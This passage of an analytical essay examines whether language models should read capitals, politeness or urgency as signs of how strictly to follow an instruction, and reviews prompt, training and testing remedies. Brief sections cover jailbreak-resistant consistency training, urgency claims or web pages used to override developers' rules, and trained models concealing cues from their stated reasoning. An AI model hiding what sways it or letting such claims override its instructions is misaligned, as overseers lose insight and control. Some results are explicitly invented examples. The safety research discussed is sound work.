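However, the model receives only the final text, where capitals added by an export tool look the same as capitals typed by an annoyed manager. Suppose there is an even chance that a tool capitalised the rule regardless of its importance, and that otherwise the selective writer chose the formatting. Capitals then have a probability of 0.8 if the rule is strict and 0.6 if it isn't, so the listener should put the probability of "strict" at 0.57 instead of 0.75. A tester who knows that a tool added the capitals can't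 fairly expect the model to ignore them completely unless it can tell this from the prompt. Reacting to a missing colon is harder to justify, because hardly anyone uses colons to show how much a rule matters.

Other differences count because writers and readers have agreed on what they mean. The clearest example is RFC 2119, the 1997 convention for internet standards under which MUST allows no exceptions and SHOULD allows some. Authors who use the convention are supposed to say so near the start of the document. REQUIRED and SHALL mean the same as MUST, so the choice among those three words doesn't matter. If a prompt says it follows RFC 2119, a model should treat MUST and SHALL alike but allow some exceptions to SHOULD, because the difference is now part of the instruction's content.

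Under Leiba's clarification, capitals matter too, because a lower-case "must" keeps its ordinary meaning. An export tool that capitalised a whole standard could therefore accidentally change its requirements.

Most prompts don't state a convention for interpreting their form. OpenAI's advice to reserve ALWAYS and NEVER for true invariants could become a convention if every developer followed it, but a model can't determine whether the developer of a particular prompt has read it.

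That leaves the cues that people dispute, because each has several common causes.

| Cue | What the writer may want | Other reasons for it |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | A favour that the model is free to decline | Habit, or caution in a second language |
| Anger | An end to a mistake in earlier answers | Frustration about something else |
| Claimed urgency | This task before any other | Exaggeration, or a phrase from a list of prompting tips |
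| Length | Unusual precision | Dictation, a legal template or a wordy style |

It is uncertain even whether a cue such as urgency or politeness suggests that a user cares more or less about an instruction. A user with five minutes left before a deadline may need an eight-word limit met at the first attempt, or may prefer to get nine words now rather than wait for eight. People are also often most polite when they need something badly. Readers can agree on what an instruction requires, as the annotators of the WISE wordings largely did, and still disagree about how much its writer cares.

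### The case for reading form

Suppose a user gives an agent six instructions for preparing a project update. Five are in plain type and the sixth is "PLEASE don't contact the client before Friday." On Wednesday, the agent finds that one figure needs the client's confirmation. A human assistant would probably leave the figure blank, because the user stressed only that instruction. The user may not have thought to add "even if it delays the update", since colleagues usually understand the emphasis. A model that ignores the emphasis misses part of what the user meant.

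*Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) provides some evidence that people value answers that respond to what their messages imply. Hota and Jokinen wrote 30 messages, ten seeking information, ten seeking guidance and ten expressing a feeling. For example, "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" implies a request for help, while "I feel so relieved today" calls for acknowledgement.

In the first experiment, 51 people sorted the messages by purpose after reading a short definition of each purpose. For the median message, 72 per cent of them chose the most common label, but for the most ambiguous message only 43 per cent did. GPT-4o matched the most common label for 26 of the 30 messages. GPT-3.5 matched it for ten, the number expected from random guessing.

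In the second experiment, five models answered the messages with and without a short description of their implied purpose in the prompt. Each of 84 people rated 20 answers from 1 to 5 and never saw the two versions together. With the description, average ratings were 0.21 to 0.36 points higher for relevance and 0.07 to 0.40 points higher for quality, depending on the type of message. The overall gains were too large to attribute to chance, though the gains for messages seeking information were not clear on their own.

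In a third experiment, 29 people compared ten pairs of answers side by side. They preferred the version written with the description in 196 of 290 choices, or 67.6 per cent. That figure overstates how often people would prefer such answers in general, because Hota and Jokinen chose the ten pairs from cases where ratings in the second experiment had differed by more than two points. They also treated the 290 choices as independent in their significance test, although the same people judged the same pairs.

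The study supports the claim that users benefit when a model responds to an unstated purpose. It doesn't show that a model should infer that purpose from form, because the researchers told the model the purpose. They also didn't include a control prompt that stated the wrong purpose, so some of the benefit might come from having any extra guidance. The messages differed in content, not just in tone or layout. Hota and Jokinen cite earlier work by Cong that found persistent failures on manner implicatures, the kind of inference that reading form requires. Hota and Jokinen tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

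### The case against

People who want the same thing write in different ways. Suppose a model breaks an emphatic word limit in 5 per cent of answers and a polite one in 15 per cent. A polite customer then gets three times as many overlong answers as an emphatic one, and can't find out why. Someone writing in a second language might leave out "please", choose "must" where a native speaker would choose "should", or translate a courtesy that sounds stiff in English. If the model interprets these choices as if a native speaker had made them, it will often misjudge what this group of people wants.

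Treating form as evidence also makes a model's behaviour harder to predict. After a complaint, a developer might capitalise one of ten rules and expect only that rule to change. But if the model assumes the developer capitalises selectively, its estimate of the probability that each of the other nine is strict drops from a half to a third. The developer could spend days looking for the cause, because the text of those nine rules hasn't changed.

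Anyone can imitate urgency, too. Suppose ten of every 100 requests are urgent and their writers all say so, while five of the other 90 writers falsely claim urgency. Two in three claims of urgency are then true. If users learn that such claims bring better service and 45 of the 90 start making them, fewer than one in five are true. Honest users with no emergency now get worse service than those who exaggerate, and users with real emergencies have lost a way to show it.

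In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, Askell and Carlsmith weigh a similar trade-off between fixed rules and judgement. Rules make behaviour more predictable and harder to manipulate, while judgement works better in unforeseen situations. They generally prefer judgement, but favour rules where errors would be severe or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. By that reasoning, claims of urgency are a good candidate for a fixed rule, at least when they could be used to get around someone else's instructions.

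### How the two sides can answer each other

Supporters of reading form can reply that unequal service comes from reading it badly. A model that reads form well learns that one user is always curt and another always wordy, and stops drawing conclusions from either habit. A model that ignores form also serves users unequally, because it works best for practised prompt writers who state every priority outright. People who rely on emphasis, as they would with a colleague, get less of what they want. They also can't predict what such a model will do, and the user who wrote "PLEASE" would be surprised to learn that the agent had emailed the client on Wednesday.

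Opponents can answer that a model often knows nothing about the writer and must then rely on averages, which fit unusual writers worst. Users who care about a limit can write "never exceed this, even if the answer is incomplete", which adds only a few words and leaves the model much less to guess. The model can also ask when it is unsure. But many users don't know that they need to spell out priorities, and answering questions takes time. In the block-building experiment, models often asked when they could safely have guessed.

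The worry about imitation depends on whose instructions conflict. A user who falsely marks one of two requests as urgent gains nothing, because this only displaces their other request. A user has much more to gain by invoking an emergency to get around the developer's rules, as does someone who writes a web page telling an agent to act at once. It is therefore fairly safe for a model to let emphasis help order one principal's requests, but not to let it raise one party's instructions above another's. The finding that social cues can outweigh official roles suggests that models have made this mistake.

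The objection about fairness is strongest for rules that are easy to follow. If a model can easily give an eight-word answer, it should do so for polite, angry and long-winded users alike, and it doesn't need to guess how they feel. A model should give disputed cues some weight only when a principal's aims conflict, the instruction's content doesn't settle which comes first, and asking would be worse than guessing wrong.

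### What OpenAI asks of its models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI argues in the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions.

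In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that warns against two opposite errors. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases its users didn't anticipate. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. The Spec's example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility but shouldn't act as if the user had already changed their mind.

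Under the Spec, as Mowshowitz describes it, models should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to satisfy every reasonable reading, and ask where necessary. It should also use what it knows about the user from earlier conversations, without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the current request. This history could help the model interpret form. For example, if a user has typed everything in capitals before, the model has good reason to draw no conclusion from the capitals.

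An instruction's authority comes from the Spec's *chain of command*, the rules for which instructions apply when several conflict. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which predates the reorganisation, explains that each instruction has a level of authority and that the letter and spirit of the higher one come first in a conflict. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy essentially unchanged. Typing in capitals therefore doesn't give a user more authority.

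The Spec also distinguishes defaults by how users can override them. Only an explicit instruction overrides what it calls user-level principles, while an implied preference is enough to override its weaker guidelines. One user-level principle is to control an action's side effects and tell the user about them. An impatient "just get this done NOW" would presumably not override that principle, though it might well justify a shorter answer. This is the nearest the Spec comes to a general rule about tone, and it covers the model's defaults, not how strictly the model should follow a rule the user has stated.

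### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution, introduced in January 2026 in the blog post *Claude’s new constitution*, says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving just one could be too literal. Someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want its argument changed. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want, avoid assuming too much about what they "really" want, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The constitution also says that asking unnecessary questions during simple agentic tasks makes Claude less useful.

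The constitution names three main principals: Anthropic, the *operators* who build products on its models, and users. It gives them different amounts of trust according to their roles. Claude should also respect an operator's right to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. It should therefore follow an operator's eight-word rule even if the rule comes with no explanation or emphasis.

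In one of the constitution's examples, a user says that their boss will fire them if the code isn't fixed, which is close to a disputed cue. Askell and Carlsmith use the example to illustrate concern for the user's wellbeing, in that Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. They neither suggest nor rule out that Claude should follow the user's instructions more strictly because of the remark.

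### What the two documents leave open

Both documents base interpretation on intent, which settles most cases where the form is accidental or follows a convention. Capitals added by an export tool reflect no one's intent, and an author who cites RFC 2119 has said what they mean by MUST. Both documents also tie authority to a principal's role, so an angry or urgent tone shouldn't give a user more authority than a developer.

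Neither settles how much politeness, anger, urgency or length should affect strictness within one principal's instructions. Telling a model to find the most plausible interpretation doesn't help when sensible readers disagree about which interpretation that is. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, and so give little guidance on difficult cases, which include these disputed cues.

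The documents also describe intended behaviour, which can differ from what the models do. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude. Even if a model followed its document perfectly, a tester would still not know the right answer for the list of nine names. If a user wrote the eight-word limit in capitals, one model might drop a planet and another might name them all, and their developers could defend either choice as the most plausible reading of what the user wanted.

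## Obtaining form-invariance and checking it

A model has to guess a rule's importance from capitals or tone only when the prompt doesn't say how important the rule is. The simplest remedy is to state the importance in the prompt, which requires no access to the model. Retraining can do more, but few people are able to retrain a model, and doing so can also make it ignore distinctions that matter.

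### What a prompt writer can do

To the eight-word rule, a writer could add "If eight words are too few for a complete answer, leave something out."

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, tested the effect of telling models that the system prompt takes precedence when the user's message contradicts it. They also asked the models to think step by step about how the system prompt and user message relate. The table gives scores on prompts with such contradictions. The last column is for models that were also trained with a method described below.

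| Model | Reasoning only (%) | Priority stated (%) | Priority stated, after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1 | 34.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7 | 47.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2 | 20.0 | 38.3 |

Adding a few sentences helped the largest model nearly as much as the training did, but it didn't help Phi-4-mini. Scores on prompts without a conflict changed by about 2 points at most, so the added text does little harm. Because the text both states a priority and asks the model to think about it, the experiment can't show which of the two caused the improvement.

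Giving the reason for a rule is harder to evaluate. Anthropic recommends it because Claude can generalise from the explanation, but publishes no compliance figures. A reason can also undercut the rule. If a prompt asks for exactly eight words because a label has room for eight, seven would fit too, so a writer who needs exactly eight should give a different reason or none.

The decision rules that OpenAI recommends for matters of judgement can be quite specific. Under its sample prompt for searching, the model starts with one broad search and searches again only under listed conditions, such as when the results don't answer the core question or the user asked for an exhaustive list. Anthropic's equivalent is to replace "Default to using [tool]" with "Use [tool] when it would enhance your understanding of the problem", which leaves much more to the model. With such a vague condition, the model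 has to guess what the condition means instead of how important the rule is. Anthropic's general test for a prompt, showing it to a colleague with little context, is a good way to check for this vagueness. If two colleagues apply the conditions to the same 20 cases and disagree about six, the model will probably be inconsistent on those cases too.

### Rewriting instructions into one standard form

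A developer can also have prompts rewritten before the model receives them. Suppose the quiz app lets teachers type their own rules. A small program, or a second model, could extract each rule and put it into a template such as "Answer using exactly 8 words. If this conflicts with completeness: not stated." The main model would then receive the same text whether a teacher was curt, polite or long-winded, so its sensitivity to their phrasing would no longer matter.

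There is little published evidence on how well this works for rules. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work that trained a small model to rewrite queries into wording that suits the target model. It objects that such methods leave the target model as inconsistent as before and add overhead to every request.

Choosing a template is also a problem, because Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that the best phrasing depends on the individual example. He measured how far a model's score on one example varies between its best and worst phrasings, and compared this with the difference between the phrasings' overall averages. If the typical example varies by 50 points but the averages differ by only 23, any fixed ranking of phrasings would leave 54 per cent of the variation unexplained. The average across his experiments, on four models of up to 8 billion parameters,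 was also 54 per cent. So although a standard form should treat all users alike, it will not be the best form for every task.

The rewriting step can also lose information. If it turns "PLEASE don't contact the client before Friday" into one plain rule among six, the agent can't tell that the user stressed it. The template needs a field for emphasis, or the application should ask the user what the agent should do if the rule conflicts with the deadline. A model that does the rewriting may itself be sensitive to form, which is easy to check because it should turn matched variants into identical text.

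### Checking the output and trying again

If a program can check a rule, the application can reject an answer that breaks it and request another. This narrows the gap in compliance between two wordings without changing the model. Suppose a model complies 80 per cent of the time under one wording and 40 per cent under another. With up to three independent attempts, the chance of at least one compliant answer rises to 99 per cent for the first wording and 78 per cent for the second. With five, it rises to almost 100 per cent and 92 per cent. Real gains will be smaller, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again.

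The earlier replies that an application sends back to a model affect whether it keeps following an instruction. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (EACL 2026), Robinette, Hard and colleagues tested instructions such as "start each response with the word 'Indeed'" in conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns. They trained no models, but compared ways of repairing a conversation after a failure. In 50-turn question-and-answer conversations, Llama 3 70B followed the instruction 77.5 per cent of the time if all its previous replies had done so, and 16.1 per cent if none had.

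To test the repairs, they inserted a non-compliant reply five turns before the end of an otherwise compliant conversation. These are the results for Gemma 2 27B at 50 turns:

| Repair | Compliance at the end (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8 |
| Replace the bad reply with a corrected one | 40.0 |
| Explain the failure and repeat the instruction | 75.7 |
| Repeat the instruction | 76.4 |
| Summarise the conversation, then repeat the instruction | 79.3 |

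Repeating the instruction helped far more than removing the bad example. That fits the dilution account, since repetition puts the rule close to the answer, but repeating a rule is also evidence that the user cares about it. Other models gained less. Gemma 7B's average, for example, rose from 56.7 to 63.3 per cent when the instruction was repeated, but fell to 53.7 with a longer repair that combined an explanation, a rewritten reply and the instruction. Robinette and colleagues attribute the drop to the longer repair repeating words that some of the rules forbid.

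### Taking the rule out of the prompt

In a long task, software can check each stage before the agent moves to the next. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, use four questions to decide which rules to move out of the prompt:

- Can a program decide whether the agent met the rule?
- Will there be lasting evidence, such as a file on disk?
- Does the rule matter when the agent moves from one stage to the next?
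- Could someone delete the sentence from the prompt without losing anything else it conveys?

A rule stays in the prompt unless all four answers are yes. For rules that meet all four conditions, StateGate gives the agent only the instructions and tools for the current stage. When the agent finishes, a separate program checks the files the agent produced, not its account of what it did. If something is missing, the agent gets a list of what is missing and tries again. After a set number of failures, the run stops.

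Huang and colleagues give the compliance rate for *m* such checks as (1 − δ)^*m*, where δ is the chance that a check goes wrong. If checks never go wrong, compliance is 100 per cent however long the context, but with a 1 per cent error rate and 20 checks it falls to 82 per cent. The formula leaves out runs that stop because the agent never produces the required evidence. Such runs can occur because software that prevents an agent from skipping a step doesn't make the agent able to do it.

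For rules left in the prompt, the paper proves that compliance tends to zero as the context grows. This result too follows from an assumption, that the chance of the model responding to any given sentence tends to zero. Multiplying these chances also assumes that rules succeed or fail independently. In McMillan's configuration files, 475 extra lines made no detectable difference, so the decline may be negligible at lengths people actually use.

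The experiment compared four ways of running one security audit, in which the agent had to find a hidden flaw in a login system. StateGate's agent decompiled 178 files, analysed all of them and found the flaw. An agent under a looser system of stage checks decompiled 25,232 files, analysed 19 and missed it. The agents in the other two setups also missed it. One task is too few to say how often StateGate would succeed, and Huang and colleagues have not yet tested its parts separately.

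Enforcement makes a rule completely strict, which is not always what the principal wants. A gate that counts words would force the model to drop a name from the list of the Sun and its planets even if the user meant the limit loosely. StateGate's first question excludes rules that involve a trade-off, so those rules stay in the prompt, where their form can still affect how the model follows them.

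### Attention steering

People who run a model on their own machines can change how it computes attention without retraining it. InstABoost, the method of Guardieiro and colleagues described earlier, adds a constant to the attention scores of the rule's tokens. PASTA, a method from 2023, scales down the attention that selected heads give to everything except the rule. If it multiplies the other tokens' weights by 0.01, a rule that had 1 per cent of the attention in those heads ends up with about 50 per cent.

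Robinette and colleagues' method fixes the share directly. It computes attention over the instruction and over the rest of the text separately, then combines the results:

a = α · a_instruction + (1 − α) · a_context

With α at 0.6, the instruction always contributes 60 per cent, however long the conversation is. For Gemma 2 27B, this raised average compliance after an inserted failure from 46.4 to 83.1 per cent, slightly higher than with any repair to the prompt. For Gemma 7B, compliance fell from 56.7 to 41.0 per cent, mainly because the model often declined to give a proper answer.

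Too much steering makes the output incoherent. At α = 0.8, Gemma 7B's measured compliance was higher than at 0.6, but its replies were largely gibberish. One began with the required "Indeed" and then just repeated "exorbit", which still counted as following the instruction. Any test of steering therefore also has to check that the answers make sense.

The method also requires someone to mark where the instruction begins and ends, and it boosts a casual preference as much as a firm rule. Robinette and colleagues varied the length of the conversation but not the form of the instruction, so we don't know whether steering narrows a gap between wordings. It should help if the gap is caused by dilution, but extra attention may not help if the model misunderstands an unusual phrasing.

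### Training on many renderings

A developer who can train the model can pursue form-invariance more directly by writing several versions of each instruction with the same content, pairing them all with one target response, and mixing the pairs into the training data. On the familiarity account, this should work because it gives the model practice with more phrasings.

Sadrieh compared training on shuffled phrasings with training on a single phrasing, using the same underlying examples. He tested the models on new tasks and new phrasings and scored their answers by overlap with a reference answer. Shuffling raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. In the two small models, more phrasings also made results more stable, though each added phrasing helped less than the one before. Choosing good phrasings did not remove the need for several, because a training phrasing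 that worked well for one model often worked badly for another.

Across all the methods Sadrieh tried, the gap between a model's best and worst phrasings was still 34 to 57 per cent of its average score. This may be partly because different phrasings of the same example can push a parameter in opposite directions during training. In one small model, this happened for 57 per cent of the parameters, and averaging the changes cancelled about a fifth of the update. When Sadrieh averaged only the changes that agreed with the dominant direction, the variation within each example roughly halved in the two small models. The two 8-billion-parameter models did not benefit, possibly because he trained only small add-on matrices in them.

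Ordinary training can also reduce sensitivity to wording. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained Qwen3 models on one fixed instruction for judging whether a passage answers a search query, then measured how much performance varied across paraphrases the models had not trained on. The standard deviation fell by 54 to 71 per cent in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but there was no clear change at 8 billion. Perhaps a model that knows the task well relies less on the instruction. However, Liu and Tang's music model became worse with new wordings after training on one. A study of varied renderings therefore needs a comparison model with the same amount of training on a single rendering. Otherwise, researchers may mistake an effect of the training itself for an effect of the variety.

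### A loss for inconsistency

Training can also penalise disagreement between forms directly. For two forms *f* and *g* of an instruction, the model's output distributions are p_f and p_g, meaning the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. The developer adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = usual loss + λ · JS(p_f, p_g)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals half of KL(p_f ‖ m) plus half of KL(p_g ‖ m). Here m is the average of the two distributions, and KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p · ln(p / m) over all tokens. λ sets how much consistency counts. Suppose a model has written eight words and will stop with probability 0.8 under *f* but 0.4 under *g*. If only one other token is possible, the divergence is about 0.086. It would be zero if the two probabilities were equal, even if both were 0.1, so the penalty encourages agreement whether or not the model complies.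 Only the usual loss, which compares the output with a good answer, trains the model to comply.

PPCL, the version that Sadrieh tested, first averages the distributions over all tokens of the response. This is a drawback for a rule about length. If the answer has ten tokens and the form of the instruction changes only the probability of stopping at the end, averaging cuts the penalty to about a tenth.

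PPCL was the best method on every measure for Llama 3.1 8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on one phrasing. In the Llama models, it made outputs more alike across phrasings on the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared with new tasks and phrasings. Sadrieh tuned λ on only one model, so PPCL might do better with more careful tuning. For now, the result is a reason to test models on phrasings they weren't trained on.

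### Consistency training

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) recorded a model's answer to a clean prompt. They then trained the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contained an irrelevant cue, such as a user's wrong opinion or text designed to get around a refusal. A developer could apply this method to form by taking the model's answers to the variant of a rule that it follows best, keeping those that pass a checker, and training the model to give them under the other variants.

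The method made the models less likely to adopt a user's wrong opinion, without lowering their accuracy on ordinary knowledge questions. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one benchmark from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. But the model also became noticeably less willing to answer harmless questions that looked dangerous.

A second version matches the model's internal activations, rather than its answers, on the two prompts. It did about as well against wrong opinions but stopped far fewer jailbreaks. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) later added versions that match attention weights and the activations of other components.

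This assumes the model behaves well on the clean prompt. If it doesn't, the training spreads the bad behaviour to more prompts. Irpan and colleagues filtered their data to avoid this. Africa and Mani (2026) showed in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that the training can make existing misalignment worse.

In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured another side effect of matching whole answers, using two models. After the training, the models followed misleading cues less often in most tests. But when a cue did sway them, they were less likely to mention it in their reasoning, because the target answers came from prompts without the cue. A model trained this way to ignore capital letters could still respond to them but no longer mention them in its reasoning.

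Their alternative matches only the rate of a chosen behaviour. The model answers each version of a prompt many times, and a program records whether each answer shows the behaviour (T = 1) or not (T = 0). If p is the rate for this version and p_ref is the target rate, each answer earns the reward

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

Suppose the model complies with a plain rule 80 per cent of the time and with a polite one 60 per cent of the time, and the target is the plain rule's rate. Under the polite rule, a compliant answer gets a reward of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and a non-compliant one gets −0.2 × 0.6 = −0.12, so compliance rises. This is close to training directly on the difference in compliance between the two wordings. But if the model complied with the plain rule 30 per cent of the time and with the polite one 90 per cent of the time, using the plain rule's rate as the target would reward the model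 for breaking the polite rule. Using the highest rate as the target avoids this.

Rate matching worked with 64 training questions, while matching whole answers needed at least 2,000. However, rate matching required 128 answers to each version of every question. On cues that were not in the training data, it did as well as answer matching in Llama 3.1 8B and better in gpt-oss-20b. After rate matching, the models mentioned the cues about as often as before or more often, except that gpt-oss-20b mentioned the cue it was trained on less often.

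Every method of this kind depends on which pairs the developer treats as equivalent. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes training models to ignore a user's background where it is irrelevant to the task, while still using legitimate context. For form, the developer would train on pairs that meet the earlier definition of invariance, such as dashes and asterisks from two servers, and leave out pairs that swap "must" for "should". Even then, the model may learn to ignore differences that the training pairs didn't cover. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and the title of *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes such a failure.

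Zheng and colleagues instead trained models to act on the distinction between system prompts and user messages. They took 7,192 prompts with checkable rules in the system prompt and had a language model rewrite half the user messages to contradict those rules. They then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the system prompt. This produced the gains in the last column of the first table, with little change in general knowledge or mathematics for most models. Mixing such examples with consistency training might teach a model to ignore accidental form without ignoring stated priorities, but that combination still needs testing.

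### An acceptance test for accidental form

A reasonable test of whether any of these remedies worked uses 100 tasks, six matched forms of the rule, and three outputs for each combination, for a total of 1,800 outputs. The forms should differ only in ways that give no evidence about what the principal wants. They could include plain text, a dash, an asterisk, a JSON field, and two rewordings that people judge to be equally strict. At least some forms and tasks should be new to the model. The team should set the pass marks in advance and run all the forms over the same period.

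Here are invented results for two models, with 300 outputs per form.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance under each form (%) | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 80, 82, 84, 86, 88, 90 |
| Compliant outputs out of 1,800 | 540 | 1,530 |
| Mean compliance (%) | 30 | 85 |
| Worst-form compliance (%) | 30 | 80 |
| Wording gap (points) | 0 | 10 |

Model A has the smaller gap, but no user should prefer it. Model B complies 80 per cent of the time even with its worst form, compared with 30 per cent for Model A. The test therefore needs a minimum for worst-form compliance, say 75 per cent, as well as a maximum for the gap.

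Chance makes the maximum harder to set. If Model B's true compliance were 85 per cent under all six forms and its outputs were independent, the measured gap would still average about 5 points. So a measured gap of 10 points proves neither a 10-point difference nor invariance. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between two of the forms extends about 6 points each way, so this test can't establish that a difference is below 5 points even if the true difference is zero. With 400 tasks, the interval would shrink to about 3 points each way.

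Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model passes only tasks 1 to 50 with a dash and only tasks 51 to 100 with an asterisk. Compliance is 50 per cent in both cases, so the gap is zero, even though changing the form changes the result of every task. Imran and colleagues therefore count such switches question by question. Sadrieh measures the variation within each example and excludes examples the model never solves, because constant failure would otherwise look like stability. A minimum for compliance is still needed, because if Model A always passes the same 30 tasks and always fails the other 70, it shows no variation on the 30 that remain after the exclusion.

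The scoring should match how people will use the model. Choi scored Qwen3-8B on product searches both by the answers it wrote and by the probabilities it gave to the two permitted answers. Training seemed to make the model more sensitive to wording in its written answers but not in the probabilities, although average accuracy was similar and nearly every written answer was valid. An application that shows users the model's text should therefore be scored on written answers. People should also read a sample of them, because a check that only counts words will accept gibberish of the right length.

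### A test in which form should matter

A model could pass this test by ignoring all form, so a second test should use a difference in form that ought to change its behaviour. The system prompt can define MUST and SHOULD as in RFC 2119. Half of the 200 tasks would have a good reason to exceed the limit, such as the list of nine names, and half would not, such as the pasta question. Before the test, people should confirm that for the first half, a complete answer matters more than keeping to a recommended length. Running each task three times with each of the two wordings adds 1,200 outputs.

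The next table shows how often four imaginary models keep to the eight-word limit.

| Model | MUST, reason to exceed (%) | SHOULD, reason to exceed (%) | MUST, no reason (%) | SHOULD, no reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the convention | 92 | 12 | 95 | 93 |
| Treats every rule as strict | 92 | 91 | 95 | 95 |
| Treats every rule as loose | 14 | 13 | 95 | 94 |
| Treats SHOULD as no rule at all | 92 | 12 | 95 | 30 |

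The two models that ignore the distinction do perfectly on easy tasks, so the tester needs tasks with a conflict to expose them. Detecting the last model also requires easy tasks, because a recommendation still applies when there is no reason to depart from it. To pass, a model should keep to the limit far more often under MUST than under SHOULD when there is a conflict, and nearly always under either word when there isn't. A team could also replace MUST with SHALL, which means the same under the convention and should give the same results.

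A model might do well here just because "must" is usually stronger than "should" in its training data. To check whether it is using the stated convention, the tester can define marks that normally have no meaning. Half of the prompts would say that rules with a dash are absolute and rules with an asterisk can be broken for the sake of completeness, and the other half would swap the two definitions. A model that uses the definitions should reverse its behaviour when they are swapped. Without any definition, it should treat the dash and the asterisk alike, as the test of accidental form requires.
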